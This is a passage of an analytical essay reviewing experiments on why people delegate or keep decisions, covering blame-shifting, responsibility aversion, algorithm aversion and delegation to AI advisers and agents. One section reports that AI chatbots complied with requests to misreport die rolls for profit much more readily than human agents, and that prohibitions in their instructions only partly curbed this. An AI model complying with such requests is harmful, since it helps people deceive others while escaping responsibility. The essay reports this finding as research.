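| Version | Who picked the unfair split | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
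|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to a person | The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegation to a person | The second player | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Delegation to a die | The dictator | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Delegation to a die | The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

By delegating to a person, the dictator avoided about 70% of the punishment for an unfair split. Delegating also earned dictators the most, 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

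Dictators delegated 56% of the time when receivers could punish and 17% of the time when they couldn't. Without the threat of punishment, two-thirds picked the unfair split themselves. When other students played the game ten times, the delegation rate rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers kept sparing dictators who delegated. This is strong evidence that people will give up a decision to avoid blame, but being blamed here meant losing money. The result therefore shows that deciding can have negative instrumental value, and it is not evidence about d.

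The option to delegate attracted dictators who would have chosen fairly as well as those who wanted to be unfair. When dictators could be punished but couldn't delegate, 63% chose the fair split and 38% the unfair one. When they could also delegate, these shares fell to 28% and 17%, and the rest delegated. Receivers were no worse off, because most delegates chose fairly. About 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split, almost the same share as without delegation.

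Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people hold a player responsible to the extent that his action made the bad outcome more likely. Given what players actually did, a group had about a 39% chance of the unfair split before anyone acted. Delegating raised the chance to 40%, because 8 of the 20 delegates chose that split, and a delegate who chose it then raised the chance to 100%. By this measure, the delegate caused nearly all of the increase, but receivers still gave the dictator about a quarter of the punishment. They may have expected more delegates to be unfair, and they may also have resented that the dictator could have guaranteed a fair split and didn't.

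Dictators who let a die decide were punished much more than those who delegated to a person, because a die can't be blamed, but they still avoided about a third of the punishment. Blame can also shift to someone with almost no real say. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013), the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes, yet people punished him more than when the dictator had picked one directly. They didn't do this when all he could do was start a random draw. People seem to blame whoever appears to have made the choice, even if that person had no fair option.

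Handing over the announcement of a decision can backfire. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell people about an unfair split. When there was room for shifting blame, people punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced the split. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons worded the news, but the result suggests that managers who send somebody else to explain their own unpopular decisions shouldn't expect the leniency that Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators received.

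### When nobody would find out

Steffel (2016), in *With great power, comes great responsibility*, describes experiments she ran with Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham on choices made for other people. In one, recounted in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, participants imagined booking a hotel for a business trip, either for themselves or for their boss, and could leave the choice to an office manager. They did so more often when the room was for the boss, especially if the options were unappealing two-star hotels rather than five-star ones. Across several such situations, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for someone else as for themselves.

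In another experiment, some participants imagined that the boss would know who had chosen the hotel, and others that the boss would never know. Participants delegated more when the boss would know, so blame mattered. But even those whose boss would never know, and so could not blame them, delegated more than people booking for themselves. Steffel concludes that expecting to feel responsible for someone else's bad outcome is enough to make people delegate.

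The hotel experiment has another possible explanation. People know their own taste in hotels better than their boss's, so they may think an office manager would choose better for the boss. Steffel and her co-authors tested this by varying whether the available coworker had any expertise. People preferred experts overall, but when all the options were unappealing, they would delegate even to a non-expert who could take on the responsibility. They were less willing to delegate if they would remain officially responsible. They also didn't want to delegate to someone of lower status, because they expected to be blamed anyway.

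Choosing for others didn't make people more likely to postpone the choice or flip a coin, either of which would have left them responsible. This pattern is hard to explain if people only wanted to avoid effort or get a better hotel. However, participants in the hotel experiments imagined the boss and the booking, and people may be quicker to pass on a decision in an imagined scenario than in a real office where colleagues notice who keeps doing it.

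### Needing to be surer when others are affected

People are similarly reluctant when the payoffs are real. In a 2018 study in *Science*, Micah Edelson and colleagues had participants lead a group and either make each decision themselves or leave it to the group. In some trials, the result affected only the leader, and in others it affected everyone. According to the University of Zurich's *Lead or Follow*, people who disliked responsibility for others needed to be more certain of the best course of action before they would decide for the group. They were no more afraid of risk or losses than other participants, and no less fond of being in control.

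According to ZNZ News' *Lead or follow that's the question*, almost everyone showed this shift to some extent, and those who showed it least tended to have more leadership experience or higher leadership scores. But they didn't earn more for their groups, so willingness to decide for others is not evidence of deciding well.

Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, looked more closely at the role of certainty. Their participants judged which of two circles contained more dots. In some trials, a correct answer earned points only for the participant, and in others it earned the same number for each of the four people in the group. Participants were just as accurate in both cases but felt less confident when the others' points were at stake. This difference remained even when they were shown after every trial whether they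 had been right.

In another version, participants could pass the question to a panel of experts. When the panel was right 90% of the time, participants did this slightly more often if the outcome would affect the whole group. When the panel was right 70% of the time, it made no clear difference whether the group was affected. Bao and colleagues fitted a model in which people compare their confidence in themselves with their confidence in the experts. In this model, the drop in confidence was enough to reproduce the extra delegation without any added dislike of deciding for others.

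This makes guilt hard to distinguish from doubt. The investor may sincerely believe he is worse at picking a fund for his sister than for himself, although he is equally good at both. An observer who accepted this belief would count his reluctance as part of B, when the responsibility caused it. The 2018 study didn't measure confidence, so its participants may have demanded more certainty when deciding for the group, or they may have felt less certain. Either would make them delegate more.

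The effect is also small compared with people's wish to decide for themselves. Most of Bao and colleagues' participants leaned toward answering on their own, even when, judging by their own confidence, the experts would do better.

### Regret over one's own choices

People can regret choices that affect only themselves, whereas guilt requires somebody else to suffer. In a pilot study reported in Steffel and Williams's *Delegating Decisions* (2017), 196 people imagined choosing between their fourth and fifth favorite ice cream flavors and being unhappy with the result. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 if they had chosen for themselves and 4.52 if they had asked the server to choose. Their rating of the server's responsibility rose from 1.69 to 3.27. Asking the server relieved people of some of the responsibility, but they still held themselves more responsible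 than the server.

In their main experiments, Steffel and Williams found that people delegate difficult choices whether or not the choice is important and whether or not the other person is an expert. They distinguish regret over one's own choice from disappointment, which people feel when a result is bad, no matter who caused it. Expecting either feeling made people more inclined to delegate, but only expected regret did so directly. This makes sense, because the other person may also choose badly, and delegating removes only the feeling of having made the choice.

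People may also avoid blame by leaving a decision to chance. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same question several times in a row and told them that they were doing so. A large majority gave different answers, which amounts to letting chance decide if only one answer counts, and some even paid for a coin flip. Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker found that people often choose a lottery between two options over either option, and that German students' university applications show a matching pattern. They explain this as responsibility aversion, in which people prefer chance because it spares them from having made the decision.

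Leaving a choice to a coin seems to help with private regret more than with blame. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, about as many participants would pay to have a coin choose as would pay to have a stranger choose. Nobody else was affected and nobody would know, so neither group was avoiding blame. But people choosing for their bosses had no extra interest in a coin, and dictators who used a die still received most of the punishment. Still, some of the people who pay for a coin may just like randomness, and none of these experiments measured regret afterwards.

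The most serious evidence comes from decisions to take newborn babies off life support. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) drew on 19 interviews with American and French parents, as ScienceBlog's *Tragic choices* reports, and on three laboratory studies with hypothetical cases. Parents usually made the decision in the United States, while doctors usually made it in France. Orfali and Gordon had earlier found from interviews, in *Autonomy Gone Awry*, that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better with the loss than American parents.

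The two countries' hospitals differ in more than who decides, and 19 interviews can't isolate the cause. The laboratory studies help because they compared people who chose for themselves with people whose doctors chose in the same case. Those who saw themselves as the cause of the decision had more negative feelings. But participants in *Tragic Choices* also resented giving up the option to decide, even though they disliked deciding. A doctor can recommend one course of action and ask whether the parents object, which gives them a say but leaves her responsible for the recommendation. If she offers them the choice instead, they become responsible even for declining it.

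### When people doubt that they can do it

People hand decisions to someone who is clearly better, though not always. In a 1980 experiment by Miller on avoiding painful shocks, participants kept control when they thought they could react fast enough and gave it up to a faster partner when they didn't. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain*, tested how willing people are to hand over control when the delegate is unpleasant about it.

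In the experiment, 77 students drew cards worth $1 to $9 from four decks and earned the average of their draws. They knew that most people averaged $5, so anything less felt like a loss. Two automated managers took turns supervising them. The Choice Manager let them pick the deck, while the No-Choice Manager picked it for them and sent messages such as one insisting that all decisions go through the manager. Students only had to find the best deck in the easy version, but in the hard version they had to discover a sequence of nine draws. Most people couldn't do this, while the No-Choice Manager did moderately well.

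In the easy task, 85% of students preferred the Choice Manager, but in the hard task 56% preferred the No-Choice Manager. This shift was associated with how capable and financially secure students felt. Students were also more satisfied with gains from their own choices than with gains from the manager's choices, but who made the choice didn't affect their satisfaction with losses.

DeCaro and colleagues see the switch to the No-Choice Manager as people giving up freedom for economic security, and compare it with support for authoritarian leaders. That is a lot to infer from a message on a screen, since the manager couldn't threaten anyone and the students could expect to be done with it within the hour. The 56% figure could equally support the opposite point. Someone who cared only about money should have preferred the manager who made money, but 44% of students still preferred to choose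 even when they were bad at it.

An earlier version of the experiment measured how much money participants would give up for the Choice Manager. When the Choice Manager paid $1 less than the No-Choice Manager, 64% would still take the Choice Manager. When the difference was $8, 93% preferred the No-Choice Manager, who told them what to do. These participants wanted the higher pay, so unlike people who avoid responsibility, they wouldn't have accepted just any delegate.

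### Handing a moral decision to a machine

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that people delegated a moral decision to an AI more often than to a person. This might seem surprising if they wanted to avoid responsibility, because people in Steffel's experiments wouldn't delegate to a person who had no authority to take the blame, and a program can't resign or apologize.

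Participants could decide which of two charities would receive a donation. If they did nothing, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child. If they intervened, $7 would instead give vitamin A supplements to seven children. Both measures can save children's lives, and the researchers actually made the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to another participant or, in a separate group, to an AI. They knew nothing else about the delegate, and they wouldn't find out which charity got the money if they delegated.

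| Sample | Delegated to another participant | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe | 6.75% | 17% |
| Germans and Americans, real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Germans and Americans, imaginary donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |

Most participants still decided for themselves. Students delegated to the AI just as often when they had to destroy one of two donation vouchers as when they had to award a donation, so making the choice more unpleasant did not increase delegation. In both samples, people who found the choice hard delegated more, which suggests that they weren't merely indifferent about the charities.

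More students delegated to the AI than to a person, mostly because more of them expected it to make a better decision. One of the 27 who delegated to a person gave that reason, compared with 30 of the 68 who delegated to the AI. The number who said they wanted to hand over the responsibility was similar, at 12 for the person and 13 for the AI. The AI had no special insight into charities, because it was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves.

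Hüholt and Szech suspect that many of these people talked themselves into trusting the AI because it gave them an excuse. To test this, they compared the real donation with an imaginary one, where there was little responsibility to escape. A sincere opinion of AI shouldn't depend on whether the donation is real. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Among those who could delegate only to a person, AI's rating was 2.47 in both cases.

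The difference is less than a fifth of a point, though, and the ratings stayed on the skeptical side of the scale, so it can't explain much of the demand. People also preferred the AI to a stranger when the donation was imaginary, by about 5 percentage points. The gap grew to about 14 points with a real donation, and more than half of that growth came from people becoming less willing to use the stranger. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people may have felt that "if a human decides, it should be me". People may like using a machine partly because it doesn't feel like letting another person take their place.

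People who delegated also felt less responsible, by an average of about three-quarters of a point out of 5, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. Delegating may have caused this, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. If delegating did make people feel less responsible, it did so even though no one else had agreed to take on the responsibility.

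### Keeping the profit and losing the blame

Someone who asks a machine to do something dishonest wants the result without doing the dishonest act themselves. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments on this kind of delegation in *Nature*. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. When they did the reporting themselves, about 95% were honest.

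Other participants had a machine do the reporting, and their honesty depended heavily on how they instructed it. Some had to write explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a two, and about three-quarters of them told it to be honest. Others set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, and fewer than one in six asked for full accuracy. Participants who chose the machine's training data also cheated more than those who wrote explicit rules.

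People who give the machine a goal can ask for money and leave the lying to it, whereas an explicit rule would make them spell out the lie. They avoid responsibility without really losing control, because they can predict what the machine will do. There may also be a simpler explanation, that a scale going up to maximum profit encouraged cheating by implying that the designers considered that setting acceptable. Either way, the instruction screen affected how honest people were, although the die and the money stayed the same.

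Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for AI chatbots. People didn't always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the humans, but the machines were much more likely to comply with requests for full cheating. Delegators know that a person can refuse such a request. Specific prohibitions in the chatbots' instructions reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

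### Do observers blame the delegator less when a machine acted?

The evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues, reviewed by Hüholt and Szech, people punished decision makers less for a bad outcome when they had delegated the task to a machine rather than to a person. But Gogoll and Uhl found that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a person. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no significant difference in how responsible people felt when teamed with another human or with a computer.

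The first two results may be compatible. Observers may disapprove of someone who leaves a moral decision to a machine, but blame that person less for a bad outcome than if he had made the decision himself. If so, a hospital manager who lets software allocate beds would face criticism when she introduced it and some protection from blame after a bad outcome. No study here followed the same observers through both stages, so this is a guess.

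In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, receivers took away about 5 points in total from the dictator and the second player, whether the dictator had picked the unfair split himself or left it to the second player. Delegating therefore shifted the blame without reducing it. When a die had picked the unfair split, the total was 3.7 points, about a quarter less. Other studies in Hüholt and Szech's review found that people blame an AI less than a person for the same wrong. If observers treat an AI partly as an agent and partly as a device, some of the blame the delegator passes on may fall on no one.

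People are also lenient toward themselves. Dong and Bocian found that when a human and an AI made a decision together, people gave the AI more of the responsibility if the wrongdoing was their own than if it was someone else's. People who delegate to an AI may therefore overestimate how readily others will excuse them.

People affected by a decision may not object in advance to a machine making it. In a laboratory experiment by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, described in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Ruled by Robots* (2022), pairs of participants earned money and then chose who would redistribute it between them. More than 60% preferred an algorithm to a person. But participants rated the decisions more favorably when a person had made them, and reacted badly to any decision that fitted no principle of fairness. People's agreement to use an algorithm may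 therefore do little to protect the person who installed it from blame if it produces a strange result.

### Why people keep some decisions and give others away

The investor who kept his own choice and gave away his sister's isn't inconsistent, and larger stakes alone wouldn't explain the difference. In the experiments where people paid to keep control, the value they put on deciding grew roughly in proportion to the amount of money involved. Steffel and Williams found that people delegate hard choices regardless of how important they are. When Bao and colleagues ran a version in which only the participant's own earnings were at stake, quadrupling the amount slowed people's answers but didn't lower their confidence. So people don't necessarily want to give away a decision when a lot of their own money depends on it.

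Bad options seem to matter more than high stakes, but only in some settings. People delegated choices of two-star hotels more readily than five-star ones, but participants in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' study delegated choices between losses no more often than choices between gains. Those participants never saw their losses, while the card players in the hard task saw theirs after every draw. People may want to give up a decision only when they feel the failure or expect to.

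People don't always delegate decisions that affect others, either. Principals in the delegation games kept decisions that affected their agents' earnings, but those agents wanted a different result, so delegating meant accepting the agent's favorite option. In the game with the unfair split, the delegate wanted the same result as the dictator, and the receivers stood to lose. Someone who delegates to a person who wants the same result risks losing little more than the credit for the decision. The investor is in this position if the colleague has no reason to favor one fund over another.

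People also differ in how willing they are to take responsibility for others. *Deciding to Decide* reports an experiment in which far fewer women than men were willing to make a risky decision for a group. The women who volunteered took no more or less risk than the women who didn't, so caution doesn't explain which women volunteered. Freundt and colleagues found that men would also pay more than women to choose for themselves alone, which suggests that part of this difference is unrelated to deciding for a group.

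The clearest difference between the two sets of experiments is whether the person deciding was being watched. The participants who paid to choose a lottery or a quiz question did so anonymously, and nobody could reproach them afterwards. Dictators also mostly kept an uncomfortable decision when Bartling and Fischbacher removed the receivers' power to punish. The premium that participants paid for control therefore probably overstates how keen a manager would be to keep a decision that her staff will blame her for.

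The prospect of blame can also lead people to keep a decision. Steffel's participants avoided delegating to subordinates because they expected to be blamed regardless. Northeastern University's account suggests that this is one reason managers fail to delegate even when their organizations suffer for it. If such a manager lets her deputy decide and he gets it wrong, she will have to answer for a choice she didn't make. She would gladly give the decision to someone who could also take the blame, though she may look as if she loves control.

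## Do people still hold on to decisions when the delegate is an AI system?

Suppose the investor's bank offers him a free program that picks funds. Its record is as good as his colleague's, and he turns it down too. Since he refused both, he may not want anybody else to choose for him, whether a person or a machine.

He thinks his own choice is worth £52 and the program's £58, the same as his colleague's. His colleague had to offer him £4 before he would let her choose, so d, the intrinsic value he places on keeping the choice, was £10, which is the £4 plus the £6 he expected to gain from her choice. If the bank also has to offer £4 before he lets the program choose, d is again £10, and it makes no difference to him that the delegate is a machine. If the bank has to offer £9, d is £15, and the extra £5 reflects his dislike of machines. If £1 is enough, d is £7, so he would rather have the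 program choose than his colleague, although he would not let either choose without being paid.

An experimenter can't distinguish these cases just by seeing him refuse the free program. The experimenter needs to offer him both a human and a machine, and to know how good he thinks each one is. For example, if he believes the program would find the better fund only 40% of the time, its choice is worth £48 to him, and he has a purely financial reason to refuse it.

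Psychologists and economists call people's reluctance to rely on algorithms "algorithm aversion". Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term in 2015, when they found that people abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than human forecasters. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes two possible causes: people may think algorithms are less able than humans, or they may dislike using them however able they are. A low opinion of their ability belongs in B, the instrumental benefit of keeping the choice, and a dislike of using them belongs in d.

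Antoniou asked participants to judge whether answers to five economic questions were correct, and varied what they were told about whether human economists or AI chatbots had written them. Participants didn't favor the humans' answers. This is some evidence against a general distrust of machines, but participants never had to give up a decision.

### Paying people to use an algorithm

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) measured how much money it takes to get people to give up control. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, they give people a series of choices between relying on their own assessment and relying on an algorithm, changing the financial terms for using the algorithm from one choice to the next.

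This example of such a menu uses invented numbers. A participant gets £10 whenever her own forecast is right, which happens 60% of the time, so she earns £6 on average by relying on herself. The algorithm is right 80% of the time, so she would also average £6 by using it if each right forecast paid her £7.50. Someone who cared only about average earnings would use the algorithm whenever a right forecast paid more than £7.50. If she switches only when it pays £9, she has turned down average earnings of up to £7.20 to keep making her own forecasts, which earn her £6.

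She may put an intrinsic value of £1.20 on making the forecast, or she may doubt the algorithm. If she thinks it is right only two-thirds of the time, she should switch at exactly £9 (⅔ × £9 = £6). Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf therefore ran their experiment with and without information about the algorithm's performance. The information made people more willing to use the algorithm when its terms were worse than those for relying on themselves. It makes sense that knowing the accuracy matters most in those cases, because the accuracy has to make up for the lower pay.

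People were therefore reluctant partly because they didn't know how good the algorithm was. Even with that information, they used it less than its performance justified. The remaining reluctance could come from a dislike of machines or a dislike of giving up control to anyone, and an experiment that offers only an algorithm as the delegate can't show which.

### A person and an AI side by side

The same two economists, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), then added a human delegate in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, which reports two laboratory experiments with real payments. One used hiring, as an example of a decision about people, and the other used forecasting, which is more analytical. In both, each participant stated how willing she was to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Because the same person gave both answers, differences between people in confidence or caution can't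 explain the gap between them.

Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when the researchers told them that both performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

This is strong evidence that distrust of machines wasn't the main obstacle, since people who distrusted machines should have turned to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that what looks like algorithm aversion may be mostly a general preference for making one's own decisions. They infer that companies that want people to use algorithms should address worries about control as well as build trust.

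The evidence for a general preference is weaker because overconfidence would produce the same pattern. A participant who overrates her ability to judge job candidates will under-use every delegate, human or machine. Telling her that the delegates do better should correct this, but she may accept that they do better on average and still think she is right about a particular candidate. Including a human delegate in the experiment rules out explanations that apply only to machines, but it doesn't rule out overconfidence.

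In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) report three studies in which people preferred to delegate to an AI rather than to a human, especially when the decision involved losses. They link this preference to social risk, the risk of depending on what another person decides to do. Hüholt and Szech found the same preference when people delegated a moral decision.

Their finding about losses fits Meemann's lottery experiment, where people seemed to mind another person's interference only when they were choosing between losses. If people don't feel that a program interferes with them, its advantage over a human delegate should be greatest in those decisions. Candrian and Scherer also found that explaining how the delegate would decide made people more willing to delegate to a human, but not to an AI. Some of the reluctance to use a human probably comes from not knowing what he will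 do. That uncertainty lowers the value of his choice, so it belongs in B. People may assume they already know roughly what a program will do.

People sometimes prefer a person to an automatic delegate. The Japanese students in Ferreira and colleagues' delegation game were less willing to hand the decision to a bot than to a person. But in Freundt and colleagues' lottery experiment, people seemed to pay less to avoid having a coin flip make their choice than to avoid having a stranger make it. Neither the bot nor the coin had any skill.

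### Trading control for better results

Many AI products also offer something between deciding alone and giving the decision away entirely. Some suggest options, and others act unless the user objects. Researchers can therefore ask how much control people will give up for a given improvement in the result.

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments, with 841 participants in total, in which people compared a human decision-maker with an algorithm. Some choices were about money and others were about romance. The researchers varied how much say each decision-maker left to the participant and how much benefit it offered, so that they could estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. For example, a participant might weigh an algorithm that promises a higher return but decides everything against a human adviser who promises less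 but leaves the final decision to the client.

Schaap and colleagues found little evidence that people reject algorithms by default. Both control and benefits affected whether people accepted a decision-maker, and people weighed them differently in financial and romantic decisions. This suggests that a control premium measured for one kind of decision won't carry over to another, even with the same delegate.

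The article also gives a reason earlier researchers found more aversion. Some studies gave participants no details about the algorithm's expertise or accuracy, or less information about it than about the human. Someone who hears that a doctor has 20 years of experience, and hears nothing about the software, has a good reason to pick the doctor even without any aversion to algorithms.

In Schaap and colleagues' design, however, control is one feature of a service, like its price. A person may want control because she enjoys deciding or because she expects to catch the service's mistakes. The weight people put on control therefore includes both d and part of B.

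### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) offered people three kinds of help from the same AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They recruited 324 people online to bargain in groups of three, and analyzed the 81 groups (243 people) in which everyone finished. Each player held chips of different colors and knew privately what each color was worth to her. On her turn, a player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined. Everyone earned a bonus, $4.50 on average, based on how much they gained from trading.

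Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each:

- The adviser recommended a move, and the player could use it or change it.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not change or veto it.

Players decided at every turn whether to use the AI's help or act alone, so they never had to hand the delegate more than one move at a time. Afterwards, Zhu and colleagues asked which kind of AI help they would prefer if they played again. The adviser was chosen by 44%, the delegate by 19% and the coach by 15%, while 21% wanted no AI.

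However, the delegate seemed to help groups the most. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trading. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 8.4 percentage points more than that, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of help and call only the delegate's gain significant in their summary, but it is no longer significant once they correct for testing all three. If the delegate had no effect, the chance of seeing a gain this large would be about 3% before the correction and 10% after it, above the usual 5% threshold. They also report a gain for individual players, but this is the group's gain divided by three, so it adds no independent support.

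Zhu and colleagues also didn't assign people at random to play with or without AI. The groups without AI came from the earlier experiment, whose recruitment, pay and interface they matched. The delegate's result also seems a little too good. In simulated games where the AI played all three seats, it achieved 59.5% of the largest possible gain. Groups with the delegate achieved about 62%, although players used it for only about half of their offers and a quarter of their responses to other people's offers. A mixture of people and AI may bargain better than AI alone, but some of the 8.4 points is probably luck.

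### Is this a control premium?

Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the adviser as a control premium, and link it to the need for autonomy in Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory. They say that they came to this interpretation after seeing the results, and that their survey didn't measure psychological needs. Their evidence is that people who preferred the adviser often mentioned control when they explained why.

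Taken at face value, the results imply that players earned about an eighth less with the adviser than with the delegate. But Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell them how well the AI bargained, and they couldn't see what they would have earned with a different kind of help. Players who didn't know that keeping control reduced their earnings can't have decided that it was worth the loss.

Doubt about the AI could explain a good deal of the preference. People who trusted AI more before the game used it more, whichever kind of help they had, though the correlation was modest (about 0.25). The players who wanted no AI at all may have been skeptical of it. They didn't seem overconfident, since they had started with the least confidence in their own bargaining.

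Zhu and colleagues think algorithm aversion is the simplest explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly, and players could change the AI's move when it was an adviser but not when it was a delegate. But calling a player's preference algorithm aversion doesn't tell us whether she wants to change the AI's move because she expects it to contain mistakes or because she likes having the last word.

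Players may also have chosen the adviser simply because it was the better option. It recommended a move, as the delegate would have, and let the player change it. Someone who cared only about her earnings should therefore like the adviser at least as much, as long as checking the move takes her little effort. Players who asked the adviser for an offer submitted it unchanged 71% of the time, so many of them used it much like a delegate with a veto. Checking was some burden, since a turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took more than 10 of them to reply, but most players evidently didn't mind enough to prefer the delegate.

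Players' use of the three kinds of assistant also differed much less than their stated preferences. They used the adviser for 55% of their offers, the delegate for 49% and the coach for 43%, yet more than twice as many people named the adviser as their favorite as named the delegate. The survey made each person pick one favorite for an imaginary future game, so many people with a slight preference for the adviser could have produced this large gap. Most players also used the delegate at least once, though someone who puts a high value on control should avoid it.

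Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's better results to a "human filter", meaning that players with an adviser or coach changed or ignored good suggestions. Some evidence supports this. When players changed the adviser's offers, they made the trade smaller more often than larger (49% against 37%). After hearing from the coach, players stuck with their decision to accept or decline an offer 96% of the time.

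But the filter doesn't explain the whole difference between the games. Successful offers made with the adviser's help created almost as much value on average as the delegate's, 3.20 against 3.29. The gap was larger for offers that players wrote without help, which created 3.11 in the games with a delegate and 2.68 in the games with an adviser. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved everyone's bargaining. They concede that the adviser's offers, which were about as good and as numerous, had no such effect, and that better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate. If they did, players may have lost less value by changing the AI's suggestions than the comparison implies.

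### Which everyday tasks people would hand over

Participants in *Choose Your Agent* had no personal reason to care about the chips. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked about decisions that people care about. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person answered questions about one randomly chosen task from each area.

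For each task, respondents imagined an AI system that could do all of it and said how much they would want the AI to do, from none (0) to the entire task (4). They also stated the most they would pay for an automated version, either once or every month.

| Area of life | Average share wanted (0 to 4) | Median one-time price | Median monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 | $5 |
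| Learning | 2.26 | $10 | $5 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 | $5 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 | $5 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 | $2 |

Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. For mental health and emotional support, 32% wanted no AI involvement. Personal finance divided people more than the average suggests, since 17% would hand over everything and 19% would hand over nothing, both among the highest shares for any area.

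People don't always offer the most money for the automation they want most. They were keenest to automate travel, but the price they would pay for it was among the lowest. They would pay the most for help at work, where they wanted less automation. The prices probably reflect how much money or time people expect a service to save them. People who expected larger savings were more likely to pay something and stated higher prices. Those who trusted the AI more were also more likely to pay something, but they didn't offer higher prices. Across all tasks, the median price was $10 for a one-time purchase and $5 a month, and about 30% of the answers were zero.

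None of these prices measures d. Suppose a woman thinks an AI travel agent would save her $25 worth of effort, but she values choosing her own vacation at $15. She would pay $10 for the service, the same as someone who saves $10 worth of effort and doesn't care who chooses. A woman who expects the same $25 saving but values choosing at $40 would have to be paid $15 to use it. She would probably answer zero in the survey, and Wheeler and colleagues excluded any negative prices. The zeros may therefore include people who would pay to keep a task as well as people who just don't need the service.

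The prices were also hypothetical, and one respondent offered $200,000. People who expected the AI to increase their expenses stated higher prices, which is odd if those prices reflect what the service was worth to them. Some may instead have stated what they expected the service to cost.

Wheeler and colleagues asked one question that comes close to measuring d, which was how much people worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI did the task. People who worried more wanted less automation, even after the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors. But a one-point increase in worry went with only 0.08 points less automation, while a one-point increase in trust in the AI went with 0.47 points more. Trust seems to matter far more, though people may also say they trust an AI because they want it to do a chore for them. Also, the worry question is about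 missing the activity, and someone can enjoy cooking without caring who picks the recipe.

People can also hand over most of the work in a task without delegating the decision. One respondent wanted an AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The AI would then do all the work, and the user would keep the right to decide. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want this sort of arrangement, but fewer than 9% of the written answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision. About two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, which could mean anything from a list of options to a finished plan. The researchers also asked this question only of people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task.

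### Why other studies find that people prefer humans

Respondents in this survey trusted human workers more than AI agents, with averages of 3.41 and 3.02 out of 5. Other studies found a much clearer preference for people. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries who should make decisions in ten situations, most of which involved serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred a human to an algorithm. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, had workers choose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide which of two workers to hire. The workers chose the manager more often. These findings contrast with Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's experiments, in which people preferred to delegate to an AI.

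Part of the explanation is that the studies gave people different options. Kaiser and colleagues' respondents and the workers in the hiring experiment could not decide for themselves, only choose between two other decision-makers. Their answers show which one they would rather be subject to, but not whether they would give up a decision of their own to either. The workers' own chances of being hired were also at stake, so they may have wanted a manager who could notice something unusual about them, which a person handing over a forecast has no reason to want.

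What people say also differs from what they do. Schaap and colleagues cite work by Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu, who found that a stated preference for human advice doesn't predict whether or how people use it. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap between the help players said they liked and the help they used. This gap may explain some of the preference for humans in surveys, but it doesn't explain the hiring experiment, where the choice of a manager or an algorithm was part of the task.

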